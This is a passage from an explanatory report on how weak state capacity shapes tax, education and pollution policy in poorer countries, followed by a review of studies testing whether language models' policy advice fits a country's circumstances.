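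Companies also avoided the minimum tax. Many of those near the threshold of 10 million lempiras declared sales just below it, and some reduced their declared sales by an estimated 15–30% to do so. This cluster was 65% larger among companies whose sales the tax authority was less able to check against other firms' reports. A turnover tax therefore also requires some state capacity, because the tax authority has to verify sales.

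In the researchers' simulation, the reform raised revenue by up to 30% and reduced total company profits by 10% through higher tax bills and lost production. Honduras would have needed a 40% profit tax to raise the same amount from large companies, and profits would have fallen by 20% because firms would have spent more on evasion. These simulations leave out the effects on suppliers and customers, and including them could make the turnover tax look worse.

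The policy also needed political support, which it lost. The Supreme Court had struck down an earlier attempt at a minimum tax in 2011. After a disputed election in 2017, the government gave way to business groups and raised the threshold to 300 million lempiras, which exempted nearly everyone.

### The best tax rate in Kananga

Weak enforcement can also change how high a tax should be. Kananga, a city of 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, is the capital of a province that raises roughly $0.30 per person a year in taxes. The governor suspected that the government should lower its rates, though an adviser might well suggest raising them. Residents had responded well when he asked for a voluntary contribution of about half the usual property tax.

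The province tested the idea during its 2018 property tax campaign. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024), in *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, analysed the results for 38,028 properties. Most owners normally owed a flat fee of about $2 a year, and owners of houses built with durable materials owed about $9. The government randomly assigned each owner the full fee or a reduction of 17%, 33% or 50%. Collectors went door to door with a printed letter stating the amount due. The letter didn't mention a discount, and fewer than 3% of owners knew their fee had been reduced. Owners couldn't pay only part of the amount due.

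| Fee | Owners who paid | Revenue per property, in Congolese francs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.6% | 217 |
| 17% lower | 6.7% | 196 |
| 33% lower | 10% | 253 |
| 50% lower | 13% | 246 |

The government collected more money per property when it cut the fee by a third or a half. It collected less when it cut the fee by 17%, but that drop could be due to chance. To estimate roughly where revenue peaks, let *T* be the fee as a fraction of the full one. A straight line through the results for the full and half fees gives the percentage of owners who pay as 20.4 − 14.8*T*. Revenue is proportional to *T* × (20.4 − 14.8*T*), which is highest when *T* is 0.69. Bergeron and colleagues made a fuller estimate, also assuming a straight line, and found the peak at 66% of the full fee.

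The revenue-maximising fee depended on enforcement. The government randomly chose some owners to get letters warning of the consequences of not paying, and others to get letters saying that paying taxes is important. The revenue-maximising fee was 41% higher among owners who received the warning. The government had also assigned collectors to neighbourhoods at random, so the researchers could compare how well each collector got people to pay. They estimated that replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones would raise the revenue-maximising fee by 42%, to nearly the existing level.

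A government planning to improve enforcement should take that improvement into account when it sets the fee. If the province chose the best fee for its existing collectors and then replaced the weakest ones, revenue would rise by 61%, compared with 77% if it set the fee to suit the improved team.

In this case, enforcement depended heavily on what owners believed. The law allowed the province to charge late payers two and a half times the fee and summon them to court, but officials rarely pursued ordinary homeowners. A warning might lose its effect once people notice that nothing happens to their neighbours. Poverty also mattered, since lower fees seem to have had more effect on owners who were short of cash. The fee that raises the most money isn't necessarily the fairest, or the one that leaves residents best off.

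Bergeron and colleagues limit their conclusion to fragile states where very few people pay formal taxes. Studies in richer countries, including middle-income ones, often find that tax rates are below the revenue-maximising level. The question "Should we raise the rate?" can therefore have opposite answers in two countries. Researchers could use these findings to test a language model's advice.

Even the form of Kananga's tax reflects what the province can do. The textbook property tax is a percentage of each property's market value, but the province had no up-to-date record of values. It charged a flat fee instead, which a collector can apply by looking at what the house is made of. Few poorer countries have up-to-date records of property values. In a World Bank survey of 159 countries outside the OECD, only a third had mapped and valued the private plots in their largest city.

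### Contract teachers in Kenya

The effect of a policy can also depend on which organisation runs it. Several trials in poor countries have found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers earn much less than civil servants, and in principle a school renews their contracts only if they do well. By the usual standard of evidence-based policy, a government could copy the idea with some confidence.

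In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested the use of contract teachers in 192 state primary schools before and during a national programme. They randomly divided the schools into three equal groups. Schools in the first group got no extra teacher, those in the second each got a contract teacher through the education ministry, and those in the third each got one through World Vision, an international charity. The contract terms were the same under both employers. The trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011.

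Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by about 0.02, effectively zero, in the ministry's. Recruitment doesn't explain the gap, since 86% of the charity's schools and 88% of the ministry's hired someone. But the gap depends on a statistical correction for the ministry's schools, which happened to have better scores before the trial. Without it, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, too close to tell apart. Bold and colleagues had good reason to make the correction and found no serious errors when they checked the random draw and the data, but the result is still less secure than the corrected figures suggest.

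Teachers under the ministry waited an average of three months for late salaries, compared with two under the charity, and the ministry's schools received fewer monitoring visits. Two-thirds of the ministry's teachers were friends or relatives of existing staff or school management committee members, compared with 37% of the charity's.

Politics probably did more damage. In October 2010, before the trial had produced results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those working for the ministry felt that the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those working for the charity. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about renewal. *The Effect of a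 Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, attributes the government's failure to political resistance and weak bureaucracy. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political reaction explains about half of the gap, but they base this on correlations among a small number of teachers.

The trial also varied teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee received training in supervising them. The best combination differed between the two employers. These are the estimated gains in schools with higher pay and a trained committee, in standard deviations:

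| Employer | Central office hires | School hires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Ministry | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Local hiring worked best for the charity and central hiring for the ministry, perhaps because the ministry already had offices that recruited and paid teachers. Each figure comes from only four schools, so the sizes mean little and the pattern could be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, advice to "give schools control over hiring" would be right for the charity but wrong for the ministry, even though both work in the same country. The results also suggest that the ministry could have run a successful programme, but it left committee training out of the national version and offered contracts that schools couldn't renew. The version in the trial most like the national one had a negative estimated effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

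### A pollution market in Surat

The evidence so far might seem to favour undemanding policies in weak states. An emissions market is among the most demanding environmental policies. The regulator caps total pollution and issues permits that add up to the cap. Factories that can cut pollution cheaply sell permits to those that can't. The regulator must know how much every factory emits, track who owns which permits, and punish factories that hold too few. Low-income countries have rarely tried such markets.

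*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes a pollution market that the researchers helped the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state, create in Surat, a city of 7 million. The market covered particulates, the fine dust and soot that coal-burning factories release. The existing rules limited the concentration of particulates in a chimney's smoke, and inspectors visited occasionally to check it. All the factories had installed some pollution-control equipment, as the law required, but about a third still exceeded the limit. The regulator could close a factory but seldom did, and it had no routine way to punish smaller violations.

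The researchers randomly assigned 162 of 318 large factories to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules. The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for the pandemic. Factories in the market emitted 20–30% less than the others. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of them had met the old limit before the market began. Trading reduced the cost of keeping pollution to a given level by an estimated 11%. The researchers estimated that the benefits of expanding the market, mostly from longer lives, would be at least 25 times the cost.

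Trading didn't cause the whole reduction. The regulator lowered the cap from 280 tonnes a month to 170 when it saw how cheap permits were, and factories in the market also faced new penalties. A fixed limit for each factory, backed by equally certain penalties, might have cut pollution too, though probably at a higher cost.

Several features of the design made up for the regulator's weaknesses:

- Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously, which removed the need to rely on occasional visits.
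- If a factory's monitor stopped sending data, the regulator assumed high emissions, and its assumption became harsher as more data went missing. Switching off the monitor therefore didn't pay.
- Each factory paid a deposit in advance, 200,000 rupees in most cases. The regulator deducted fines from it and didn't have to go to court to collect them.
- The fine was twice the maximum permit price for each kilogram not covered by a permit, so officials had no amount to negotiate.
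- A subsidiary of a commodity exchange ran the trading, and factories practised with play money for two rounds before the market opened.

In an earlier randomised trial, factories that installed the monitors polluted as much as those that didn't, because the regulator could legally impose penalties only on the evidence of samples taken in person. If Gujarat had stopped there, the monitors would have been a case of isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the form of a working institution without its function. They became useful when their readings led automatically to fines.

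The regulator also showed early that it would enforce the rules. In the first period, two factories held too few permits. One paid its fine from its deposit. The other hadn't paid the deposit, so the regulator closed it for two weeks, until it paid the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The market thus depended on the old power to close factories. The Wire's *Pollution markets may hold promise but regulatory mechanisms remain crucial in India* argues that such markets can't yet replace ordinary regulation, and this episode supports that view.

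Other governments would struggle to reproduce some of these conditions. The researchers first proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, and a national panel had to write technical standards for the monitors before any state could require them. The market opened nine years after the proposal, with the researchers on its oversight committee. It covered a few hundred large factories in one city, a much smaller task than supervising every workshop in Gujarat. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. It also quotes a more sceptical view that such trading may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

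### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

Another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, introduced a system that used fingerprints and smartcards to verify people's identity when they collected pensions and wages from a public employment scheme. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, evaluated the system by randomising the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received it. Workers on the employment scheme got their money faster and more predictably, and less of it was lost before it reached them. The time these workers saved was by itself worth as much as the system cost.

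The state managed this without first reforming the officials who had handled the money. Banks and their contractors enrolled recipients and paid them through agents in the villages. The government also let people collect payments without a card where the new system wasn't ready. After two years, only about half of payments in the areas with cards were made using them, but people who depended on the money hadn't lost access to it. Requiring fingerprints from the first day could have prevented more fraud, but left some of the poorest people unpaid.

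### Is a simple policy always safer?

A policy that is simple to describe can be hard to carry out, even though "keep it simple" is sensible advice to an overloaded agency. Surat's old rule set a single limit for every chimney. To enforce it, inspectors had to visit many factories, measure honestly and persuade their superiors to punish an owner who might have influential friends. The market's rules take pages to explain, but they left officials with fewer decisions that an owner could influence.

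Simplifying a policy can also remove the part that makes it work. When Chile created a market for particulate emissions, it couldn't yet measure them well, so it used the capacity of each factory's boiler instead. Greenstone and colleagues point out that this gave factories no credit for running a filter or changing fuel, which are among the cheapest ways to reduce particulates. The market eventually closed, after falling gas prices had led many factories to switch fuel anyway. Kenya's ministry likewise made its teacher programme easier to run by dropping the committee training, which may have been its most important part.

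"Keep it simple" is therefore no more a universal rule than best practice is, because the right policy depends on who has to carry it out. With a turnover tax, the revenue authority with 40 auditors would not need to check firms' costs, but whether the tax would raise much money depends on how firms make their sales. If many sell to the government or to large companies that report their purchases, the auditors can compare those reports with the sales the firms declare, even on paper. If most sell to the public for cash, firms can hide sales as easily as they invent costs, and the authority might do better with a flat fee for each type of shop.

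## What have tests of language models' policy advice found?

No published study appears to have tested whether language models fit their advice to what a particular agency can do, or whether they recommend policies that poorer states lack the capacity to carry out. In the several studies that come closest, researchers asked experts to rank models' recommendations against those of human authors, compared models' choices with those of local specialists, or changed the country in a question to see whether the answer changed. Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

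### Recommendations for China's social security

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, tested complete written recommendations, which are what an official would usually get from an assistant. They took ten papers published in *Chinese Social Security Review* in 2024, on topics such as pensions, care for the elderly and insurance for delivery riders. They removed the recommendations from each paper and gave the rest to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models had to propose "actionable policy recommendations" in Chinese without searching the web. Three experts then ranked the models' recommendations alongside the originals, without knowing who had written which.

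DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers and second for the other. The human authors usually came second, and GPT-4o came last nine times. If the three sets of proposals had been equally good, DeepSeek-R1 would have come first nine or more times by chance about once in 2,800 tries. These three experts clearly preferred its proposals, even though the sample is small. Other experts might not, and these three might not if the topic were tax or policing.

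The experts also wrote comments, which the researchers sorted into common types of praise and criticism. DeepSeek-R1 did better than the human authors on concrete measures, numerical targets and coordination between departments. It did worse on practicality and on controlling cost and risk, and the experts thought its proposals would meet more resistance. They more often criticised GPT-4o for being vague and for proposing things that local offices would struggle to carry out. The researchers define this last criticism partly as demanding too much of "grassroots execution capabilities". It is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring assumptions about institutional capacity.

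The paper on delivery riders shows why experts can favour a proposal that is hard to carry out. Many riders have no clear employer and so lack social insurance. The human authors recommended checking labour contracts regularly and extending existing local pilots. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that delivery platforms connect to the national social security system and deduct contributions automatically, while officials monitor the payments in real time. A blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter, would store each rider's orders and hours. The government would also rate the platforms' compliance, and riders who kept up their contributions would earn points towards school places and public housing.

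DeepSeek-R1 added a short feasibility assessment, which listed the cost as controllable, the technology as mature and social resistance as low. A reader could at least check these claims. China has a national social security platform, so the claim about technology may be right. But the assessment did not estimate the plan's cost, and the experts' general complaints about cost and resistance suggest that such reassurances deserve little trust.

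GPT-4o assumed institutional capacity when it advised on disabled elderly people, recommending more community care centres and more professional carers. Ke and colleagues point out that China is already short of 3 million care workers, and that its existing workers are unevenly spread across the country. The human authors proposed free tuition and extra pay to attract people to the job. But their list was also ambitious, since it included full coverage of long-term care insurance and regional platforms for health data.

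The study's method may have put the human authors at a disadvantage. Models tend to write bullet points and researchers write paragraphs, so Ke and colleagues hid the difference by having DeepSeek-R1 condense the human texts into bullet points. People who weren't among the judges checked that the summaries kept the original meaning. But even an accurate summary can lose the reasons and conditions that make a proposal convincing, while the models' lists kept theirs. Summaries also tend to remove specifics, and the experts praised DeepSeek-R1 for being specific.

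Ke and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o partly to its Chinese training, but the two models also differ in other ways. Unlike GPT-4o, R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, which could explain its more detailed plans. R1 is also newer, so its training text could have included some of the ten papers. A fairer test of local training would compare two models that are otherwise similar.

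The Chinese state is also much stronger than most governments at its income level. It can plausibly order every delivery platform to share its data, and it has offices that could use the data. If experts found the model's plans expensive and hard to carry out even there, the same plans would probably cause more trouble in a weaker state. But Ke and colleagues didn't ask about a weaker state, and a model might propose something simpler for one.

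### Homelessness in four cities

Another test is whether a model chooses the policies that local specialists would. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested this on homelessness policy in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, a small city in Indiana. They prepared 170 dilemmas for a non-profit organisation, each with four possible policies. Forty dilemmas were set in each city and ten in no particular place. In one, a Barcelona charity must advise the city whether to spend 24 million euros on homes built from shipping containers, permanent flats, rent vouchers, or land that residents would own jointly.

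Two experts in each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten local dilemmas and the ten general ones. Macau had no experts, so the study can only compare models with each other there. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four policies form six pairs, and for each pair the two rankings either agree or disagree about which policy is better:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ 6

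Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

In Barcelona and South Bend, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the experts' rankings at least as well as the experts matched each other's. It did worse in Johannesburg, where it matched the experts on an average of 64% of pairs (a tau of 0.28), while the two experts matched each other on 75% (a tau of 0.50). The other models' first choices also matched the main local expert's less often in Johannesburg than in the other two cities.

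The result is consistent with models knowing poorer places less well, but the evidence is weak. Ten dilemmas contain only 60 pairs of policies, so the gap between 75% and 64% amounts to about seven pairs. In the paper's first version, which compared GPT-4.1 with one expert per city, the model's rankings matched the Johannesburg expert's slightly better than the South Bend expert's (0.20 against 0.10). Its first choice matched the expert's in five of ten dilemmas for Johannesburg and six of ten for South Bend. The experts from the two cities also differed from each other on the general dilemmas, where they chose the same policy only 40% of the time and their rankings were almost unrelated.

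Whether a model agrees with an expert also doesn't show whether its advice fits a state's capacity. One Johannesburg dilemma concerned people using drugs in public. The expert wanted a surge of police to restore order. GPT-4.1 ranked that last and preferred a site where people could take drugs under medical supervision, because it would save more lives. The disagreement may reflect different values, or the expert may have doubted the city could staff such a site and keep it open. A surge of police requires capacity too, including officers who don't take bribes. The researchers recorded which policy each side preferred, but those preferences don't show what either thought the city could do.

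In South Bend, GPT-4.1 chose the easier option for people living in their cars, a monitored car park, while the expert chose grants to create permanent rooms. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the model favours immediate physical safety, whereas the experts gave more weight to skills, independence and belonging. This difference in priorities doesn't consistently make the model's choices more or less demanding.

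The test's format also limits what it can show about unworkable advice. The models only chose among four policies, so they couldn't propose an unworkable one of their own. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the dilemmas and policies, starting from one Barcelona example by the researchers, and people then reviewed them for realism. That review would have removed some of the unrealistic options that a study of capacity assumptions needs. The decision-maker was also a non-profit, whose problems differ from those of a tax office or ministry.

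Four of the models made the same first choice as the local expert more often when the researchers named Johannesburg and asked the models to take the location into account, even though the dilemmas already contained local details. This suggests that a model may have relevant information about a place but not use it until someone tells it to. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the test used only ten dilemmas and one expert.

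The researchers also simulated some of the policies in Barcelona, with 80 imaginary homeless people over two months. In three dilemmas where GPT-4.1 and the expert chose different policies, the model's choices generally met people's needs slightly better. In the first, people's sense of belonging averaged 0.84 under the model's policy, 0.79 under the expert's and 0.82 with neither, on a scale from 0 to 1. But another language model had set each policy's effects by making small changes to a table of how far each action satisfies each need, and people automatically received any benefit entered there. The simulation doesn't check whether a city could hire the staff or pay the bills, so it also assumes that the city has the capacity to carry out each policy.

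### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

Advice that takes account of a country's circumstances should change when they do. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas, for Spain and for Germany. The prompt gave the size of the budget and described the country's main problems. Spain's included youth unemployment, a housing crisis and poorly funded long-term care, while Germany's included the integration of over two million refugees and the cost of its energy transition. Both descriptions mentioned an ageing population. The researchers ran each combination of model and country six times in April 2026, which produced 48 budgets.

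Only Claude proposed substantially different budgets for Spain and Germany. It gave pensions and older people 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany, and it gave health 22.4% in Spain and 25.7% in Germany. Grok raised the share for migration from 3.4% in Spain to 4.8% in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries.

Claude's answers for Germany also varied from run to run. The share it gave to pensions ranged from about 15% to 26%, while all six runs for Spain fell between 24% and 26%. The difference between the averages is too large to be due to chance, but someone who asked about Germany only once could have received a figure typical of Spain. The change also may not have been an improvement. Germany has an ageing population and pensions are its largest social expense, so a good adviser might not have cut their share.

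The researchers compared the models' budgets with typical European social spending:

| Area | Average of the four models | European spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Health | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Children and family | about 6% | 8–10% |
| Employment | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany | 1–3% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public discussion more than actual government spending. Housing and youth unemployment are often in the news, but pensions are the largest expense. GPT-4o gave pensions only about 8% of the budget, and a government that followed this advice would have to break its promises to millions of retired people.

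Part of the gap, however, comes from comparing shares of different totals. The European figures add up to nearly 100% without education, justice or the environment, all of which the models had to fund. A model that gave those areas 30% of its budget and divided the rest as European governments do would spend only about 30% of the total on pensions, and so would seem to neglect them.

Actual spending is also a poor standard for judging advice. Governments owe pensions because of promises they made decades ago, and a reformer might reasonably want to spend more on housing than Spain does now. In weak states, budgets match what happens in practice even less closely. If a model had reproduced the budget of India's school programme perfectly, the government would have learned nothing from it about how to get absent teachers into the classroom.

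The paper's significance tests contain a mistake. With six runs for each of two models, the test statistic for comparing them can't exceed 36, but the paper reports values of 555 and 628. The researchers probably counted every sub-category of spending as a separate observation, which would make the differences between models look more certain than they are. The averages don't depend on these tests.

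Comparing a model's advice for two rich countries, Spain and Germany, can show whether it responds to context, but shows little about whether it accounts for institutional capacity. Both governments can pay pensions on time, run job centres and inspect hospitals. If a model recommends the same budget for both, it may overlook their different needs, but either government could carry out the plan. Budget shares also don't show how the money would be spent. Five percent for employment could pay for cash benefits through an existing office or for a new training agency that takes years to build. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán recommend extending the test to emerging economies, where social spending is much lower.

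### Advice that mentions the country but ignores it

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, made a wider comparison in personal finance. It gave leading models the same household investment problem for 21 countries, in each country's own language. The recommended investments were nearly the same everywhere, although the models' explanations referred to local circumstances. The recommendations varied more by model than by country. The models also did not account for the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them.

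Investing savings is very different from reforming a ministry, and a household doesn't need courts or inspectors to follow the advice. But the result shows that a model can discuss a country fluently and recommend what it would have recommended anyway, so someone evaluating policy advice would be misled by looking for references to local conditions. To find out whether a fact about the country affected the recommendation, the evaluator has to change the fact and see whether the recommendation changes.

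Two smaller projects concern Africa directly. One is *Evaluating Contextual Bias in LLM-Generated Climate Change Policy Recommendations* (Mabena and Moyo, 2026), a student project at the University of Pretoria. The students had Cohere's Aya Expanse, a Mistral model and Meta's Llama 3.3 write climate policies based on newspaper articles from South Africa and Britain. They assessed the policies for bias and feasibility, then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict whether a policy was applicable to South Africa. The design is unusually relevant because it compares a rich country with a middle-income one and considers feasibility. But the students give no numbers in their summary, and they say that limited data and differences in vocabulary made the task difficult. If South African and British newspapers use different words for climate policy, a classifier might learn the vocabulary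 instead of what makes a policy feasible.

*AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) used a very small Llama model to generate policy scenarios, and the model could consult documents from United Nations climate conferences. The evaluators, most of them other language models, gave the scenarios scores above 70% on every measure. But the language models' relevance scores agreed only weakly with the human evaluator's. The paper warns that training text from Western sources could produce scenarios that don't suit African priorities, but it didn't test whether this happened.

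### Predicting the effects of shocks in Kenya

Advice also depends on a model's assumptions about how a country's economy works. Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling*, tested this for Kenya with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a more recent model than most of those above. The researchers, most of whom work at the International Food Policy Research Institute, wrote 80 economic scenarios, such as a rise in world energy prices or a change in a tax. For each one, they asked Gemini a single plain question, as an official without special training might, about the effect on Kenya's economy and households.

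IFPRI has a mathematical model of the Kenyan economy with 46 sectors and ten groups of households. Eight of its economists used it to analyse the same scenarios, and so did an AI assistant that the researchers had built to operate it. Three senior economists graded all the answers and had to agree on every grade. They awarded the top grade, "policy-ready", this often:

| Criterion | Gemini alone | IFPRI's economists | AI assistant with economic model |
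|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 60.5% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Depth and trade-offs | 38.2% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Objectivity | 59.2% | 100% | 100% |

One scenario cut cereal farming's productivity by a fifth, as a severe drought would. In IFPRI's model, poor people in the cities suffered most because the shortage raised food prices. Many rural Kenyans sell more crops than they buy, so the higher prices made up for part of their loss. Gemini predicted that rural households would suffer most, and a government that relied on its answer might have sent aid to the wrong places. Gemini did best on trade, where textbook relationships such as "a weaker currency helps exporters" hold in most countries. It did worse on taxes, often because it did not account for the government spending or saving the money it collected.

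The test favoured the answers that used IFPRI's model. The graders had spent decades working with similar models, and the scenarios were changes that such models are designed to analyse. The graders penalised Gemini for predicting that farmers would take their children out of school, because nothing in the economic model supported it, but families in a real drought might do that. Gemini also might have done better if the question had asked it to compare groups of households. Even with these reservations, the drought example shows Gemini giving a plausible general story instead of a fact about the country.

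The missing fact was about Kenya's economy, not its government. No scenario required a new agency, and the graders didn't consider whether the tax authority could collect the taxes in question. But a model that assumes all farmers lose from a bad harvest may also assume that all ministries can run a database. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. It argues that models used to recommend epilepsy drugs fail by "applying the wrong prior in the target health system", not because they lack medical knowledge. In other words, their starting assumptions about which drugs are available, what they cost and how often patients return come from elsewhere.

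### Guessing the reasons for Romanian laws

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 proposed Romanian laws and asked them to write the official justification for each. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the real documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

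All the models did better on laws that followed a familiar pattern. They averaged about 4.5 on laws that implemented European Union rules or amended procedures, compared with 3.9 on a law that reserved money for a particular religious institution. Laws of the latter kind have a local political history that a model is unlikely to know, so the models made up plausible reasons. Claude Haiku tended to identify the right kinds of argument but support them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

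This is weak evidence about policy advice, because the test measured how well models predicted what officials had written, and a model can perfectly reproduce the official case for a bad law. The judging model also gave higher scores to longer answers, which may have exaggerated the lead of GPT-5 and Claude. The pattern would still matter if it also held for advice, because a law copied from abroad comes with a standard justification that a model can write well whether or not the country can enforce the law. Readers could easily mistake a well-argued memo for evidence that the reform suits the country.

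### Do models share economists' views?

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of elite economists on 885 general statements about economic policy. The models mostly agreed with the panel where it had a clear consensus, and did worse where the economists disagreed. A model that follows the consensus will often be right, but its agreement with the panel doesn't show whether it can recognize when to abandon a standard conclusion, such as the one against turnover taxes.

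Models may also be too generous in their ratings. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT models with economists at the International Monetary Fund on questions about the links between economies and their financial systems. In 2024 the most advanced models gave the same answer as the economists to 76–81% of yes-or-no questions. The models also gave higher ratings than the economists, with less variation, and struggled with open questions that required a deep understanding of the context. The study didn't test whether models rate the feasibility of reforms in the same way, but if they do, they would give high ratings to both risky and safe plans.

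A third line of research tests models' values. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to evaluate economic situations that differed in several factors at once, to measure how much weight they gave each factor. A preference for lower unemployment over lower inflation, for example, could influence a model's advice to any government. But models with opposite preferences could make the same mistake about a government's capacity, such as recommending a programme that needs 500 inspectors to a country that has 20.

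### Which parts of the question have an answer?

The strongest evidence is on whether models adjust their advice to the country at all. Some adjust it only slightly, even when the prompt describes the country's problems, and models differ greatly in how much they adjust. The tests that found this covered budgets and household investments, which are narrower tasks than planning a reform, and newer models may do better.

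Some evidence suggests that models' proposals can be difficult to carry out, but it comes mainly from three experts' comments on advice to China, so it can't show whether the problem is worse in weaker states. The Johannesburg comparison and the errors about Kenya are consistent with worse advice for poorer countries, but they don't measure whether a government could carry out the model's recommendations.

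It is still unclear whether models assume more institutional capacity than human advisers do. In the Chinese study, the experts had doubts about how practical DeepSeek-R1's proposals were, but preferred them overall to those of specialists who had researched the subject. Foreign consultants and donor agencies have often recommended reforms that governments couldn't carry out, so a model could make the same mistake and be no worse than the usual alternative. None of these studies compared a model with the consultants a poorer government could hire.

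These studies also didn't vary an agency's capacity while keeping the country the same. They therefore don't show whether an assistant would drop the risk scores and suggest a higher registration threshold if the official mentioned the 40 auditors, the paper files and the slow courts. The Johannesburg models' response to a reminder about location gives some reason to hope it would, but models in the household study ignored debts and assets stated in the question, which is a reason for doubt.

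## Why might a model default to rich-country reforms?

Suppose an assistant recommends risk-based audits to a tax office that keeps its returns on paper. The assistant may lack information about the office's paper records, or it may have information that such offices are common and still produce the usual list of reforms. Better data about poorer countries would help in the first case but might not in the second.

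Five explanations seem plausible, and several could be true at once. No published study appears to have tested any of them on reform advice, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

| Explanation | How it would work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Governments and donors publish more plans than accounts of failure, and models learn from what they publish | Models give the same advice after further training on audits of failed reforms |
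| Missing knowledge | Models have seen too little about poorer countries to know what their agencies can do | Models describe an agency's limits correctly when asked, but overlook them when giving advice |
| Missing details in the question | The user doesn't describe the agency, so the model assumes a typical one | The advice stays the same when the user describes the agency |
| Preference training | Raters reward long, complete plans and can't see whether they are feasible | Models recommend equally demanding reforms before and after this training |
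| Human example | Consultants and aid agencies give this advice, and models reproduce it | Consultants with the same information recommend less demanding reforms |

### Plans and accounts of failure

Officials write many of a reform's documents at the start, including a strategy, a law and a loan agreement. If the reform stalls, they have little reason to write about it. A model trained on these documents may learn to list measures for raising tax revenue and seldom mention that a ministry abandoned one of them.

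But models' training text also includes a good deal about failed reforms, because auditors, donors' evaluators and academics publish studies of them. A model may use this material when someone asks why reforms fail, yet leave it out of a reform plan because published plans rarely discuss failure. If so, adding more of these studies to the training text might not help much.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In the study of social budgets, all four models departed from European spending in similar ways for both Spain and Germany. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán infer that the cause is the training text rather than each developer's later adjustments. However, the developers all adjust their models towards answers that people like, which could also produce a shared pattern. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that models offer a restricted range of solutions to climate change,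 poverty and homelessness. For example, they underreport reforms of landlords' practices. This suggests that models concentrate on a few familiar options, though not necessarily ones that are hard to carry out.

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers could count how many documents about risk-based audits mention the staff required or report that the audits never began.

### What models know about poorer countries

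Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, for eight AI statistics, such as the number of AI patents, for each of 213 countries and territories. Of the 1,704 answers, 11.4% gave a number, 44.0% stated that the model lacked the information, and most of the rest discussed the subject in general terms. Ten of the 30 countries for which the model most often refused to answer or reported lacking the information were in Sub-Saharan Africa. Hung concludes that the model's information is concentrated on richer countries.

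The audit is weak evidence. Its questions were about 2025 figures, which weren't available to a model from 2024, so declining to give a number was usually the right answer. Hung did the audit during a two-day hackathon and didn't check whether the numbers were correct. The 30 countries with the most refusals include Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia, while the 20 with the most numerical answers include Laos and Madagascar. Angola is on both lists, which can happen with only eight questions per country.

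In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked 100 questions about population and health statistics, using the same questions for Nigeria, Britain and the United States, and took the correct answers from official figures. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49–50% on the other two countries. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on Britain and the United States, but none of the eight scored above 29% on Nigeria.

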